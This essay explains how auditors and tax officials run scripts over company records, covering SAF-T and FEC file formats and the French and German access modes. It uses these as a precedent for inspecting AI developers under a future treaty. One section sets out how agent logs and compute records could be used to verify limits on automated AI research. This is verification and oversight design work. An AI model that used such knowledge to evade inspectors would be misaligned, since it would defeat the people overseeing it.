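# Audit and tax inspection scripts on company systems as a precedent for AI treaty inspections

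## What auditors and tax officials run on company data, and why AI inspectors would need the same

Financial auditors and tax officials examine companies largely by running software over their records. A big company records millions of sales, payments and wages in a year, more than any person can read, so the inspector (the auditor or tax official) uses programs that sort the entries, add them up and pick out unusual ones. The programs may run on a copy of the data on the inspector's machine, or on the computers of the host, the company under inspection. Accountants have worked this way since the 1960s, and companies, audit firms and governments have since settled who may see which records, how to check the software, and what the inspector may take away. These arrangements are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because, if states ever agree to limit AI research, someone will have to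 inspect AI developers, and much of the evidence will be in the developers' computer records.

### The auditor and the tax official

A financial auditor checks whether readers can rely on a company's published accounts. According to ICAEW's *Directors' duties*, a guide from the accountants' institute for England and Wales, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the annual accounts give a true and fair view and are free from material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to mislead people who rely on the accounts. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, and an auditor who finds a few small mistakes can still sign the audit report.

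The auditor here is someone from outside the company. *Features of Seven Audit Software Packages*, a 1977 National Bureau of Standards guide for computer specialists, distinguishes the external auditor, who belongs to an accounting firm and gives an independent opinion on a client's accounts, from the internal auditor, an employee who investigates for management. In Britain, the shareholders normally appoint the external auditor and the company pays the fee. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the auditor reports to the company's members, who in most companies are the shareholders.

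A tax official works for the state, and the company has no say in who comes. The official checks whether the company has declared and paid the right amount of tax. This often involves the same records an auditor reads, but the official mainly looks for understated profits, such as when a company leaves a real cash sale out of its books. An auditor is mainly concerned with overstated profits, such as when a company invents a sale in December to improve its results.

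Auditors and tax officials differ more in their powers than in their methods. British auditors have a legal right of access at all times to a company's books, accounts and vouchers, as the ICAEW guide explains, and can require officers and employees to answer questions, except where legal privilege protects the information. An auditor cannot search a building or fine anyone, but can withhold a clean opinion. Under *AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator for audits of listed companies, the auditor can accept the accounts except for a stated matter (a qualified opinion), state that they do not present the company's position fairly (an adverse opinion), or decline to give an opinion (a disclaimer). *ISA 705 (Revised)*, the edition of the international standard issued by the South African regulator IRBA, has the same three categories.

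The American standard, as quoted by the audit-industry body CAQ (2020), lets an auditor who has found nothing wrong issue a qualified opinion if restrictions on the scope of the audit prevented an unqualified one. A company that keeps an auditor away from its records therefore risks having the refusal appear in the audit report, where lenders and investors will read it. This is a strong sanction against a company that needs to borrow or sell shares, but a weak one against a company that does not care what outsiders think.

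Tax law generally lets the authority demand records and punish a refusal, so the tax official does not depend on the company's reputation. In Britain, for example, Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008 lets a tax officer require documents by written notice and lets the authority charge penalties if the company does not comply. Where records are missing or unusable, tax authorities can commonly estimate the tax due, and the company must then show that the estimate is wrong. The company can usually appeal, but only in the courts or tribunals of the state claiming the tax.

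### Ledgers, extracts and scripts

Auditors and tax officials usually start from the general ledger, the complete record of a company's accounting entries. Every entry has equal debits and credits, so the ledger's total debits must equal its total credits. For example, when a company pays £500 in rent, its bookkeeper debits £500 to the rent account and credits £500 to the bank account. Companies also keep more detailed files alongside the ledger, such as the payroll, customer invoices and the stock list.

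Inspectors seldom work on these files while the business is using them. They take an extract, a copy of selected records from the live system, and run an analysis script on it, which is a saved set of commands. ACCA's *Auditing in a computer-based environment (2)*, an article for accountancy students, offers a simple case: report every employee who earns more than $1,000 a week. In SQL, a common language for questioning databases, the script could be three lines long:

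```
SELECT employee_number, job_title, gross_pay
FROM   weekly_payroll
WHERE  gross_pay > 1000
```

The first line names the columns to show, the second names the file to read, and the third sets the condition. The program goes through the payroll row by row, compares each wage with 1,000 and copies the rows that meet the condition into a new file, the result file, without changing the payroll. Suppose the company has 4,000 employees and 30 rows come out. Each of the 30 is an exception, a record that the test flags for follow-up. Most will have an innocent explanation. A senior engineer may well earn that much, but a trainee on the same list needs a closer look. The software reads all 4,000 wages but the inspector needs to look at only 30, which is a large part of why the method interests anyone with secrets to protect.

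Accountants use the term computer-assisted audit technique (CAAT) for any audit procedure that uses the computer as a tool. The payroll query is one, and so is feeding invented transactions, some deliberately wrong, into the host's system to see whether its controls catch them. Generalized audit software, a narrower term, means a ready-made program that reads many file formats and runs standard audit tests without changing the data, so the auditor picks a test from a menu instead of writing code. HKICPA, the Hong Kong accountants' institute, calls these "package programs" in its practice note on CAATs and contrasts them with purpose-written programs, which the auditor, an outside programmer or even the host may write for one job. Under the note, auditors are responsible for establishing that a program is valid for the purpose before they use it, whoever wrote it.

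### From printouts to the auditor's own computer

In paper ledgers, auditors could trace a figure from the final accounts back to the original invoice, because each entry carried a written reference to the one before. The National Bureau of Standards guide describes how this trail, which auditors had always relied on, disappeared into files that only a machine could read when companies moved their books onto computers. Some auditors responded by auditing "around the computer", which meant comparing inputs with outputs and ignoring the processing between. Auditing "through the computer" meant examining the processing as well. An auditor could do that by reading the code when programs ran to a few hundred instructions, but by 1977 large systems had tens of thousands, too many to check line by line. The guide also warned that auditors who relied on computer specialists to explain the system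 might lose their independence.

The first auditors to analyse client files by computer had no computer of their own. *Fifty years of IT auditing*, a history in the Dutch professional journal Compact, describes how they wrote programs in COBOL, the usual business language of the time, and carried them to the client in suitcases of punched cards. They ran the cards on the client's mainframe or occasionally on one belonging to a friendly insurance company, and they had to make sure that nobody had tampered with their programs or data on someone else's machine. The work was expensive, and one large accounting firm, now part of KPMG, employed as many as thirty programmers for its annual audits alone.

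Ready-made packages spared auditors most of the programming. The accounting firm Haskins & Sells built one of the earliest, Auditape, in 1965 for its own audits and later licensed it to others. Porter (1969), in *Generalized Computer-Audit Programs*, considered it the most promising system of its kind because an auditor with no special knowledge of computers could use it on many kinds of records. The auditor filled in a specification sheet, a keypunch operator transferred it to cards, and the client's computer read the cards together with a tape of audit routines. The system converted the client's file into a standard format, then selected, totalled or printed data as the cards specified. An accountant who tried it, quoted in the retrospective column *50 years ago*, welcomed an end to searching through "voluminous printouts". Other large American firms independently built rival systems in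 the same decade, and a master's thesis, *A comparative analysis of Haskins and Sells' "Auditape"* (1972), compared two of them with Auditape.

Running an outsider's tape on a company's mainframe was a considerable intrusion. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the Auditape versions for two older types of computer contained their own operating system and needed the whole machine while they ran. Compatibility was also a problem. GAO's *From Auditape to Computer Assisted Audit Techniques* (1976) describes how the United States Congress's audit office first tried the package in 1969, on duplicate tapes from the federal housing agency. Auditape did not suit the agency's computer, so GAO wrote its own programs, reusing accounting routines from the agency's software after studying them thoroughly. This saved work, but any mistake that GAO missed in those routines would reappear in the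 audit.

The personal computer arrived in the early 1980s, and Compact's history says that standard packages such as ACL and, a little later, IDEA spread soon after. Auditors could now take an extract of a company's data away and analyse it on a machine they controlled. The change was slow and incomplete. ACCA's article, from the late 2000s, reports that many auditors of small companies still audited around the computer, partly because of cost. The Hong Kong practice note treats the company's computer and the auditor's own as equally acceptable choices. At large firms, file analysis became less common in the 1990s, when auditors put more trust in testing a company's internal controls, but it has since come back as data have become easier to access.

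Running audit software on the company's own mainframe protected the company better, because the data stayed in the building and its staff could watch. Compact's *Automation and IT audit*, another history, records that Dutch auditors in the 1970s stressed the need for the client to be present when audit software ran. An extract on the auditor's laptop protects the auditor better, because it is much harder for the company to interfere with once the auditor has it, but it also means that a copy of the company's books has left the company.

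### The same problem at an AI developer

No international agreement limiting AI research exists. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither includes any means of enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. President Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Researchers, including Shih, Song and colleagues in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), are working on inspection anyway because they reason that governments are more likely to make commitments they can check.

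Limits on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems, would be especially hard to check by traditional methods. Inspectors can interview human researchers, and there are few at the frontier. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. He expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and anyone with the hardware can copy those systems at will. But the systems leave records. A developer's job records list which programs ran on which chips, when, and at whose request. Its compute accounts show how much processing each job used. Its agent logs record what each AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) read, wrote and tried. An inspector might ask for every job above a certain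 size that matches no research plan on file with the inspectorate. This is the same kind of query as the payroll one, with processing time in place of wages. Summaries from the developer would not be enough. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, and Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, argues that such records need not be held by the developer alone.

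Giving inspectors these records is risky because they are worth stealing. A leaked payroll embarrasses a company, but a leaked agent log could give a competitor months of experiments, including the failed ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts algorithms, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the industry's most sensitive information. It notes that states have historically insisted on inspection methods that do not leak security secrets or, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. A treaty inspector might also come from a rival state. Such an inspector could not turn to the courts, as a tax official can, and might not be able to affect a company's reputation, as an auditor can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers,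 proposes a much harsher consequence than an auditor's disclaimer. If inspectors could not get enough assurance about how AI chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off.

An inspection of this kind, whether of a payroll or of a data centre, has to settle three questions:

- Who gets at the data? Someone has to choose the records, make the extract and run the script, and whoever does so can cheat.
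- Why should either side trust the software? The host may fear a program that copies or damages more than it should, and the inspector may fear a machine that feeds the program a false file.
- What stays confidential? Even the 30 rows from the payroll disclose something, and the two sides have to agree who may see them, who may keep them and for how long.

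## Setting record-keeping duties and a standard file format

The payroll query in the previous section works only if the company recorded its wages, still has the file, and has a column called gross_pay that holds the figure the inspector expects. A script cannot recover wages that a company never recorded or has since wiped. If one company stores weekly pay in that column and another stores monthly pay, the script will run at both without an error but give a wrong answer at one of them. Governments therefore set rules, years before any inspection, on what a business must record and keep, and on the layout in which it must be able to hand the records over.

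### Keeping records that a computer can read

A printed ledger could satisfy older record-keeping rules, but a script can do little with a printout. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) addressed this in Revenue Procedure 98-25 (1998), which applies mainly to businesses with assets of $10 million or more. A business that keeps its books on a computer must retain the computer records themselves for as long as they may matter for tax, in enough detail to trace entries back to the source documents. It must also document the layout of its files and the meaning of each field, and be able to show that the records agree with its books and its tax return. If it loses records, it must promptly notify the IRS and propose a way to replace them. The procedure does not impose a common format, so US inspectors still have to learn each company's layout from its documentation.

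French law also requires companies to keep computerised accounts in electronic form. BOFiP's *Présentation de la comptabilité par la remise d'une copie des fichiers* (2014), guidance in the French tax administration's official bulletin, therefore held that handing over a copy of the files added nothing to a company's existing duties. Companies may need old records even after the normal time limit for an inspection has passed. For example, if a company still sets a loss from eight years ago against its profits, the tax authority may question that loss. Under the 2014 guidance, the company had to supply a file for the old year as well, provided that its accounts were already computerised and it still held them in electronic form.

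The OECD's *Guidance for the Standard Audit File* (2010), written for tax authorities and software developers, treats reliable records as a precondition for any test. It defines reliable records as those that people can trust as a full and accurate account of the transaction. Under the guidance, reliability should come from a company's internal controls together with technical security, because an exported file can be no more reliable than the system it came from. Companies must also keep the original records, because an inspector may need to compare the file with them.

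### The four parts of SAF-T

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the first version of its Standard Audit File for Tax (SAF-T) in 2005. It covered the ledger, customers, suppliers, and details such as invoices, orders and payments. Version 2.0, from April 2010, added stock and fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. SAF-T is an XML schema. XML is a text format that puts a named tag around each piece of data, and a schema lists the permitted tags, their order and the kind of value each may hold. A company can keep its books in another form as long as its accounting software can export a copy in SAF-T.

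Oracle's *Denmark Standard Audit File for Tax (SAF-T) Report Structure*, a software manual, describes the four parts of the Danish version. The header identifies the company, the software that produced the file and the criteria used to select the data. An inspector should read it first, because the rest of a file that covers only March can look complete.

The master files hold the standing information that transactions refer to by code: ledger accounts, customers, suppliers, products and tax rates. Another manual page, *Master Files*, requires a code and a name for each ledger account and has an optional field for the account's number in a standard list prescribed by the authorities. If one company numbers its sales account 4010 and another 8200, the same script can still find sales at both, provided both give the standard number.

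The third part, the general ledger entries, is divided into journals, which group entries of one type, such as sales or payments. Each journal contains transactions, and each transaction contains debit and credit lines. The fourth part, the source documents, holds the invoices and other transaction details behind the entries. National schemas keep this outline but add much more detail. AED, the Luxembourg tax authority, describes its version in 133 pages.

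The design assumes that master-file information stays the same for the whole period. If a supplier's bank account changes in June, a file with only the December details will not show the change, which an inspector looking for diverted payments would want to know about. The OECD leaves countries and developers to handle such cases. A SAF-T file also contains only summary figures for payroll, so the query for wages above $1,000 would not work on it. The payroll edition of the OECD's *Guidance for the Standard Audit File* (2010) sets out a separate format, on the grounds that most businesses run payroll on a separate system.

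### One sale in two places

Suppose a company sells goods for 1,000 plus 23% value added tax (VAT), so the customer owes 1,230. In the source documents, the invoice record gives the invoice number, date, customer code, net price, tax rate, tax and total. According to the manual page *Source Documents*, the invoice number must come from a consecutive series, so an inspector who sees invoices 417 and 419 will ask about 418.

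The same sale appears in the general ledger entries as one transaction with three lines:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Customers (money owed to the company) | 1,230 | |
| Sales | | 1,000 |
| VAT owed to the tax authority | | 230 |
| Total | 1,230 | 1,230 |

If this were the only transaction in the file, the ledger part would begin like this:

```
<GeneralLedgerEntries>
  <NumberOfEntries>1</NumberOfEntries>
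  <TotalDebit>1230.00</TotalDebit>
  <TotalCredit>1230.00</TotalCredit>
```

*General Ledger Entries* documents a version in which all three figures are required. The first is 1 rather than 3 because it counts transactions, not lines. The invoice part has its own count and totals.

A script can now test the records without anyone reading the invoice. It can recalculate 23% of 1,000, compare the invoice total with the customer's debit, and check that all the lines in the file add up to the stated totals. If a company reduced the sale to 800 in the ledger but forgot to change the invoice, the invoice total would not match the debit.

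A company that left the sale out of both places would pass all of these checks. Its own software calculates the totals from whatever is in the file, so an inspector can use them to detect a damaged or incomplete copy but not a sale that nobody entered. To find such a sale, the inspector needs a figure from another source, such as the bank.

SAF-T also has built-in constraints. For example, every customer code in a transaction should have a matching entry in the customer master file. The OECD concedes that these constraints may not work properly when an inspector asks for selected records instead of the full set, because the software may not be able to select the matching entries too.

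### Fields that a company cannot fill

Accounting programs store different data, so SAF-T marks each field as mandatory or optional. Software may omit an optional field only if the data are unavailable. It must always include mandatory fields, and the OECD calls for a placeholder of the right type where there are no data, such as "not available" in a text field. The file then passes a format check even though that field gives the inspector no information.

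The Danish tax authority's *Technical description Danish SAF-T format for cash register data* puts some fields in a third category, "mandatory if available", because what a cash register stores varies with the vendor, model and software version. France does the reverse of the OECD's placeholder rule. If a company's software does not hold an item that may be blank, the file must still include the column, but the company must leave the cell empty rather than fill it with zeros or spaces. The French rule seems safer for automated tests, since a script can treat a filler zero as a real amount. But because the rules differ, a script written for one country's files may misread another's.

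### Writing the standard with the software industry

The OECD drafted SAF-T through a group of tax officials, software developers and representatives of the accountancy and audit professions. The developers were important because most companies buy their accounting software, so a company ordered to produce a file for a tax authority can only produce what its software is able to export. The OECD says the key issue is whether the software can create the right file at the right time, and warns authorities that developers may be unable to comply with a specification that is too rigid. The accountants also had an interest, because internal and external auditors can use the same file.

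Two companion notes came out in the same month and, like SAF-T, are voluntary guidance for countries. One sets standards for accounting software and describes the controls that tax authorities expect in it. Its main principle is that auditors should have ready access to the data for compliance tests, which check whether a company's controls work, and substantive tests, which check the figures. It recommends SAF-T for exporting the data. The OECD describes the other note as a detailed inventory of the tests that tax auditors perform and that businesses could run themselves.

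If the tests are published, an honest company can run them on its own file and correct mistakes before it sends in a tax return. A dishonest company also learns what to expect, but it would still have to make its invoices, ledger, stock and payments agree with one another, and knowing the tests makes this only somewhat easier.

### On demand or every month

Countries that adopt SAF-T have to decide when companies must submit the file. LookupTax's *SAF-T*, a vendor's guide, distinguishes three arrangements: companies file on a schedule, submit the file only when an auditor asks, or just need software that can export it. Norway has required the file on demand since 2020. Poland requires a monthly file, which has also served as the VAT return since 2020. Romania requires regular filing and began with its largest taxpayers in 2022. Portugal, which introduced its version in 2008, collects invoice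 data every month and requires invoicing software to sign each invoice in a chain that exposes later changes.

In a November 2025 list written partly with AI, the trade news site VATupdate also names Austria, Luxembourg, Lithuania, Angola and Denmark among countries that have adopted or proposed SAF-T. According to the list, Bulgaria was to phase the file in from 2026, Mozambique had proposed it, and Ukraine had paused.

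Filing on demand leaves more data with companies, because those that are not inspected hand over nothing. But a company may discover only during an inspection that its software cannot produce a proper file. Some authorities issue validator programs so that companies can check the format earlier. Under France's 2014 guidance, the three-month limit on visits to smaller businesses did not run until the company had supplied a file in the required format, so the delay did not reduce the inspectors' time.

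Monthly filing exposes faulty software sooner and lets the authority compare companies, for instance by checking the VAT a buyer reclaims against the VAT the seller declared. But the authority then holds detailed records on every business in the scheme, though it has no reason to suspect most of them. For a company with valuable secrets, this is a much larger concession than letting an inspector see the same file once.

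### How far national versions differ

The OECD lets countries adapt SAF-T within limits. A tax authority can add fields at marked points in the schema, make an optional field mandatory, or shorten a text field from nine characters to eight. If it drops a mandatory field, or lengthens the text field to ten characters, its version no longer conforms. The OECD cautions that every deviation creates extra work for developers who sell in several countries.

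Software manuals suggest that the work is considerable. Infor's *Electronic SAF-T Report Version 2 for country version Norway* lists what the export leaves out, including products, physical stock, assets and all source documents. The invented sale would appear in that file only as three ledger lines, so the inspector would have to ask for the invoice separately. Infor's *Electronic SAF-T Report Version for country version Lithuania* describes a separate export with its own list of omissions. Oracle's *Portugal SAF-T for Accounting* describes a file in which all numbers appear without a minus sign, so a script that recognises refunds by their negative amounts would miss them.

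### The French accounting-entries file

France uses its own format, the *fichier des écritures comptables* (FEC). Companies with computerised accounts have had to provide it in inspections announced since January 2014, normally at the inspector's first visit. The FEC is narrower than SAF-T because it contains the accounting entries but not the invoice files behind them. BOFiP's *Format du fichier des écritures comptables* (2017) lets the company choose between XML and a flat file, a plain table with one row for each ledger line.

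One of the bulletin's examples is a purchase of tools for 565 euros plus 110.74 in VAT, at the 19.6% rate of the time. It takes up three rows, for the purchase, the tax and the 675.74 owed to the supplier, all with the entry number 53. Entry numbers have to rise through the year without gaps, which makes a deleted entry easier to notice. But companies may number each journal separately, so a purchase and a sale can both validly be entry 53. A script that searches for duplicates has to read the journal code as well as the number.

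The file must show individual transactions, not monthly totals, with some exceptions. A shop may enter a day's cash sales as one sum if each was for no more than €76 and it keeps the details elsewhere. A company may also enter totals when a separate business system holds the details, as with an insurer's premiums. These exceptions are practical, but small cash sales are among the easiest to leave out of the books, and the inspector has to go back to till rolls or similar records to check them.

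Even a fixed list of fields can be interpreted in different ways. The 18 items of information in each FEC include the date an entry counts in the accounts, the date of the supporting document and the date the company validated the entry. Software publishers took the first date to mean the day someone typed in the entry, according to a question and answer on the French tax authority's website, impots.gouv.fr, but the tax administration disagreed. If a company makes a sale on 28 December and its bookkeeper types it in on 5 January, using the typing date would move the income into the next tax year. BOFiP therefore requires the date of the event when it differs from the typing date or, failing that, the date of the document or the end of the month. A standard log file for AI developers would need to define fields such as "start time" just as carefully, since that could mean when a researcher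 submitted a job or when the chips began running it.

### Formats for private auditors

Financial auditors face the same variety of systems but cannot impose a format by law. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, has published voluntary Audit Data Standards since 2013. They specify files and field names for the general ledger and for areas such as sales, purchases and stock. The International Organization for Standardization followed in 2019 with ISO 21378, which covers similar data for auditors of all kinds. ISO 5401 extended it in 2024 to data for customs and indirect taxes such as VAT. *Audit data collection*, a summary by the standards seller iTeh, lists the extension's expected users as tax and customs auditors, audit firms, software vendors and companies' own tax staff.

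When a standard is voluntary, an auditor can offer a shorter and perhaps cheaper audit to a client that exports its data in the standard form, but the client may decide that changing its software costs more than it saves. Tax authorities have had more influence over what accounting software can export because companies must comply with their requirements. Still, the private standards show that auditors want the same basic tables even when no government requires them.

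### Evidence, cost and live invoice reporting

The case for SAF-T rests largely on plausible expectations. The OECD, which was promoting its own standard, predicted lower costs for businesses and tax authorities, inspections aimed more accurately at real errors, and better archives. Its guidance contains no measurements of these benefits, and the OECD wrote only that several of them "may" follow.

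The effect of requiring a standard file would be difficult to measure. Governments often introduce the file together with other measures against VAT fraud, so a rise in tax revenue could come from any of them. A country that phases in the requirement by company size offers a better test, because researchers can compare businesses just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. The extra tax collected per inspection could be a misleading measure of success, because it may fall if companies use the file to correct their own mistakes.

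Businesses object to the cost, and the OECD usually replies that they already have most of the data. An earlier OECD guidance note on transaction information makes this point and aims to ask for little beyond what ordinary accounting needs. This is a good answer for a small firm that uses a standard accounting package, because the package's developer can write the export once for all its customers. It is less convincing for a multinational with several linked systems, which has to match its own fields to each country's schema. The OECD accepts that large companies with complex data may need a custom solution. Differences between national schemas add to their costs, but the OECD can only urge tax authorities to limit these differences, since each authority controls its own schema.

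A newer objection is that live reporting may make the audit file obsolete, though it is more likely to replace the invoice part of the file than the ledger part. The OECD's *Digital Continuous Transactional Reporting for Value Added Tax* (2026) describes how more and more countries require companies to report invoices or transaction data to the tax authority immediately or almost immediately. An authority that received the 1,230 invoice on the day of the sale has less need for a file that repeats it a month or a year later. But these systems serve mainly, and in some countries only, to manage the risk of VAT fraud and error. A company's taxable profit also depends on entries that involve no customer invoice, such as the yearly loss in value of a machine, a reserve for bad debts or a change in the value of stock. France requires all of these in the FEC.

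## Choosing who runs the analysis and on whose machine

Once a French company has handed over its FEC, the official may sort and total the entries to see whether they agree with the company's tax returns. The company has no say in this. But an official who suspects that a company has moved December sales into January, and so into the next tax year, also needs an analysis of its orders, contracts and invoices. The access mode, meaning who runs this analysis and on whose machine, largely determines who sees the data and who could tamper with the result. French companies choose the access mode themselves, whereas in Germany the official chooses it.

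### The written request

The French procedure comes from article L47 A II of the tax procedure code. Légifrance's *Livre des procédures fiscales*, the code on the French government's legal website, gives the text in force in May 2025. Officials who plan to process a company's computer data must first tell the company in writing what they want to investigate. The company then chooses one of three modes, also in writing:

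- (a) Officials do the work on the equipment that the company uses.
- (b) The company runs some or all of the processing itself, following the officials' written instructions.
- (c) The company keeps the work off its equipment and gives officials copies of the documents, data and programs under inspection.

BOFiP's *Contrôle des comptabilités informatisées* (2012), an instruction the tax administration replaced in December 2013, describes the procedure in detail and includes a sample request. In the sample, the official needs to compare the dates of contracts and orders with the dates of invoices to check that the company has invoiced the income it earned in the right year. The request had to be specific enough for the company to make an informed choice, but did not have to be a technical specification. The procedure did not apply if the official only wanted a printout of a report that the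 system already produced.

In the current section of the bulletin, BOI-CF-IOR-60-40-30, the written request is still meant to let the company make an informed choice. *Traitements informatiques et contrôle fiscal*, a 2022 article by the French law firm CMS, quotes this aim from the January 2021 version. The chapter's introduction, BOFiP's *Contrôle des comptabilités informatisées* (2017), lists the same three modes.

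Under the 2012 instruction, every further request needed its own letter, and the company could choose differently each time. It might hand over copies of its invoices in March, for example, but insist in April that officials read its contracts on the premises. BOFiP presented this freedom as compensation for the staff time, equipment and software that the law required companies to provide. According to CMS, nothing in the law prevents a company from also switching to another mode before the time allowed for the processing runs out.

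The law also entitles the company to the names and office addresses of the officials who process its data or supervise the work. CREDAF (2016), a network of French-speaking tax administrations, reproduces a French form letter in which the inspector says that a named colleague will help with the computer processing.

### One query in three modes

Suppose the company's tax year is the calendar year and the official is checking 2024. A simplified script, which leaves out the contract dates, could look like this:

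```
SELECT order_number, order_date, invoice_date, net_price
FROM   orders_with_invoices
WHERE  order_date <= '2024-12-31'
AND    invoice_date > '2024-12-31'
```

The script lists the orders that customers placed by the end of 2024 but the company invoiced after that date. If the company has 60,000 orders on file and the script finds 45 exceptions, the official will want to see the delivery notes for those 45, because goods that a customer ordered on 29 December may well have left the warehouse in January. Many companies keep orders in one system and invoices in another, so the file "orders_with_invoices" may not exist until someone matches the two by order number.

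In mode (a), the official does the matching and runs the script at the company. The 2012 instruction required the company to provide a working environment, including the data and the documentation, and to protect its own data and systems while the official used them. The official could also run test data. CMS's 2020 article *Mise en œuvre de la procédure de traitements informatiques* reports that these rules had changed little. In practice, the company provides a room and usually a Windows PC, with a text editor that can open very large files, a query tool and a folder for the official's work. CMS advises companies to let the official take away only the results, which here are the 45 rows and not the 60,000 orders.

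When CMS wrote, no court had decided whether in mode (a) the company may make the extract itself or must let the official do it. CMS thought the law and the official guidance suggested that the official should make it, perhaps with one of the company's computer specialists at hand. The answer affects how reliable the 45 rows are, because whoever makes the extract can leave orders out.

In mode (b), the official turns the general request into detailed instructions with a deadline, and the company's staff write and run the script. They return the 45 rows in a prescribed electronic format. The 2012 instruction called for a deadline that the company could meet while running its business. A company that could not accept the instructions had to propose an alternative in writing before the deadline. The official could re-sort the results or add subtotals. The official acknowledged receipt only if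 the results were legible and matched the request.

A company that runs its own inspection query could delete the ten most damaging rows from the results. To guard against this, the law has since 2017 let officials demand copies of the underlying data under mode (b) as well. The company has 15 days to supply them, and officials may do all or part of the processing on the copies. If officials get 45 rows where the company reported 35, the company will have to explain the difference. But this power also means that a company cannot rely on mode (b) to keep its order files on its premises.

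In mode (c), the company copies its order and invoice files and the official runs the script on the tax authority's machine. Under the 2012 instruction, the company had to include a description of the files, giving the name, type, position and length of each field and the characters that separate fields. Without it, the official might mistake a delivery date for an order date. If the processing leads to a higher tax bill, the authority must give the company the results by the time it proposes the correction.

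Mode (c) gives the official the most freedom, because the official has the files and can go on to list, for example, the sales to one customer or the orders cancelled in December. The written request should limit the work to the announced subject, but the company is not present and would find it hard to tell if an official went further. The law requires the authority to destroy the copies before it collects the tax. In all three modes, officials who took a sealed copy of the files during an earlier surprise visit can compare it with what the company supplies.

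### Time to choose and time to deliver

In mode (c), the 15-day limit for copies runs from the company's written choice of that mode. In mode (b), it runs from the officials' demand for copies, if they make one, and the officials set the deadline for the processing itself. The law sets no fixed period for preparing the equipment in mode (a), though CMS reports that officials allow about seven days on average.

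The law also sets no fixed period for the company to choose, and the current guidance leaves this to the officials. CMS reports that the specialist inspectors who deal with the largest companies generally allow five to seven days and say so in their letter. Other offices usually allow some time too, but their letters do not always mention it, and some companies choose on the day the letter arrives, even in front of the official. A company probably cannot make an informed choice that quickly, because it first has to find out whether its systems can produce what the official wants.

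The courts have given companies little help with this. In 2019, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected a claim to the 30 days that French law allows for answering certain tax enquiries. It treated the tax authority's request as part of the normal dialogue of an inspection and accepted that seven days had been enough. In 2021, the appeal court in Lyon held that a choice made on the day of the letter did not invalidate the inspection. The appeal court in Paris reached the same result for a driving school, but noted that the school had not been refused a request for more time. This suggests that a refusal might have helped the school, and CMS advises companies to ask for time formally.

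Smaller companies cannot use up the three-month limit on visits by responding slowly, because the 2012 instruction excluded preparation time from the limit, much as the later guidance did for a late FEC. In one of the instruction's examples, the inspection begins on 24 January and should end by 23 April. The company chooses mode (a) on 30 January and has the equipment ready on 6 February. The six full days between those dates do not count, so the inspector can stay until 29 April. A second request with its own waiting time would move the end date again.

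### Refusal and delay

A company that does not choose a mode is obstructing the inspection. Under article L74 of the same code, the authority can then estimate the taxable amount itself, and CMS warns that the extra tax may carry a penalty of 100%. The fine for failing to hand over the FEC is much lower: €5,000 or 10% of the extra tax, whichever is greater, as BOFiP reported after a change in the law in 2014. On extra tax of €200,000, that fine would be €20,000, while the penalty for obstructing the computer processing could be €200,000.

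The 2012 instruction listed examples of obstruction, several of which did not require bad faith. The list included failing to answer or taking far too long to choose, choosing a mode that turned out to be technically impossible, and processing that came too late or did not answer the official's question. An inspection that failed because of the company's organisation or an outside contractor also counted. BOFiP described the common element as the computer inspection being impossible in practice.

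A company that picks mode (b) must produce a correct answer, and one that picks mode (c) must produce complete, readable copies within 15 days. If it fails, it may face an estimated tax bill even though it was trying to cooperate.

### Why some companies let officials in

CMS describes a strong temptation for companies to choose mode (a), even though it lets tax officials onto their computers. The main reason is the 15-day limit, because companies want to check that files or results are consistent before handing them over, and this takes time. Some inspection offices are flexible about the deadline, while others enforce it strictly, particularly when they use a generic request, a template for one tax topic that is meant to suit many kinds of business.

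A template may require data that the company's system does not hold in that form. For example, a wholesaler that takes orders by telephone may have no field for the contract date of each sale. In modes (b) and (c), the wholesaler would have to work out what the official means and build the missing data before the deadline. In mode (a), the official uses the system directly and sees that the field does not exist. Another reason for small companies to choose mode (a) is that they often have no one who could write the query or extract the files.

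These reasons are mostly about deadlines and staff, but mode (a) also suits a company that worries about secrecy, because article L47 A II gives officials no right to demand copies in that mode. The company still has to provide a system that works as it did in the years under inspection, which can be difficult if it has since replaced its software. The 2012 instruction recommended mode (c) as a possible solution, because a company could prepare copies of its files before changing systems.

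CMS's account comes from advising companies and includes no count of how many choose each mode. CMS also recommends hiring a specialist adviser, a service it sells, so it has some interest in making the procedure sound difficult. Still, the incentive it describes follows from the text of the law, which applies the 15-day limit only to modes (b) and (c).

French officials do not seem to have used the procedure much. A working group's review from January 2018, on the website of the tax staff union Solidaires Finances Publiques, found that computer processing was still too rare and that inspectors were making little use of the functions of ALTO2, one of their software tools. The group wanted every inspector to be able to carry out the procedures in article L47 A without help. An older guide from the trade federation FNTP describes a different practice, in which specialist computer inspectors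 came in only when the general inspector ran into a problem or wanted someone to examine the system first.

"Too rare" is a judgement against what the working group hoped for, and the situation may have changed since 2018. Full processing is probably rare because officials can answer many questions from the FEC alone, without any letter or choice of mode. It also takes skill and several exchanges with the company, so inspectors with limited time may keep it for cases where they have already found something suspicious in the FEC. The French procedure therefore has a long legal history but perhaps not much daily use, at least outside the largest companies.

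### Germany's three modes

German law offers a similar set of modes but lets the official choose among them. Section 147(6) of the Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*) sets them out, and the finance ministry's 2019 guidance on electronic bookkeeping, known as the GoBD, explains how they work. Practitioners call them Z1, Z2 and Z3.

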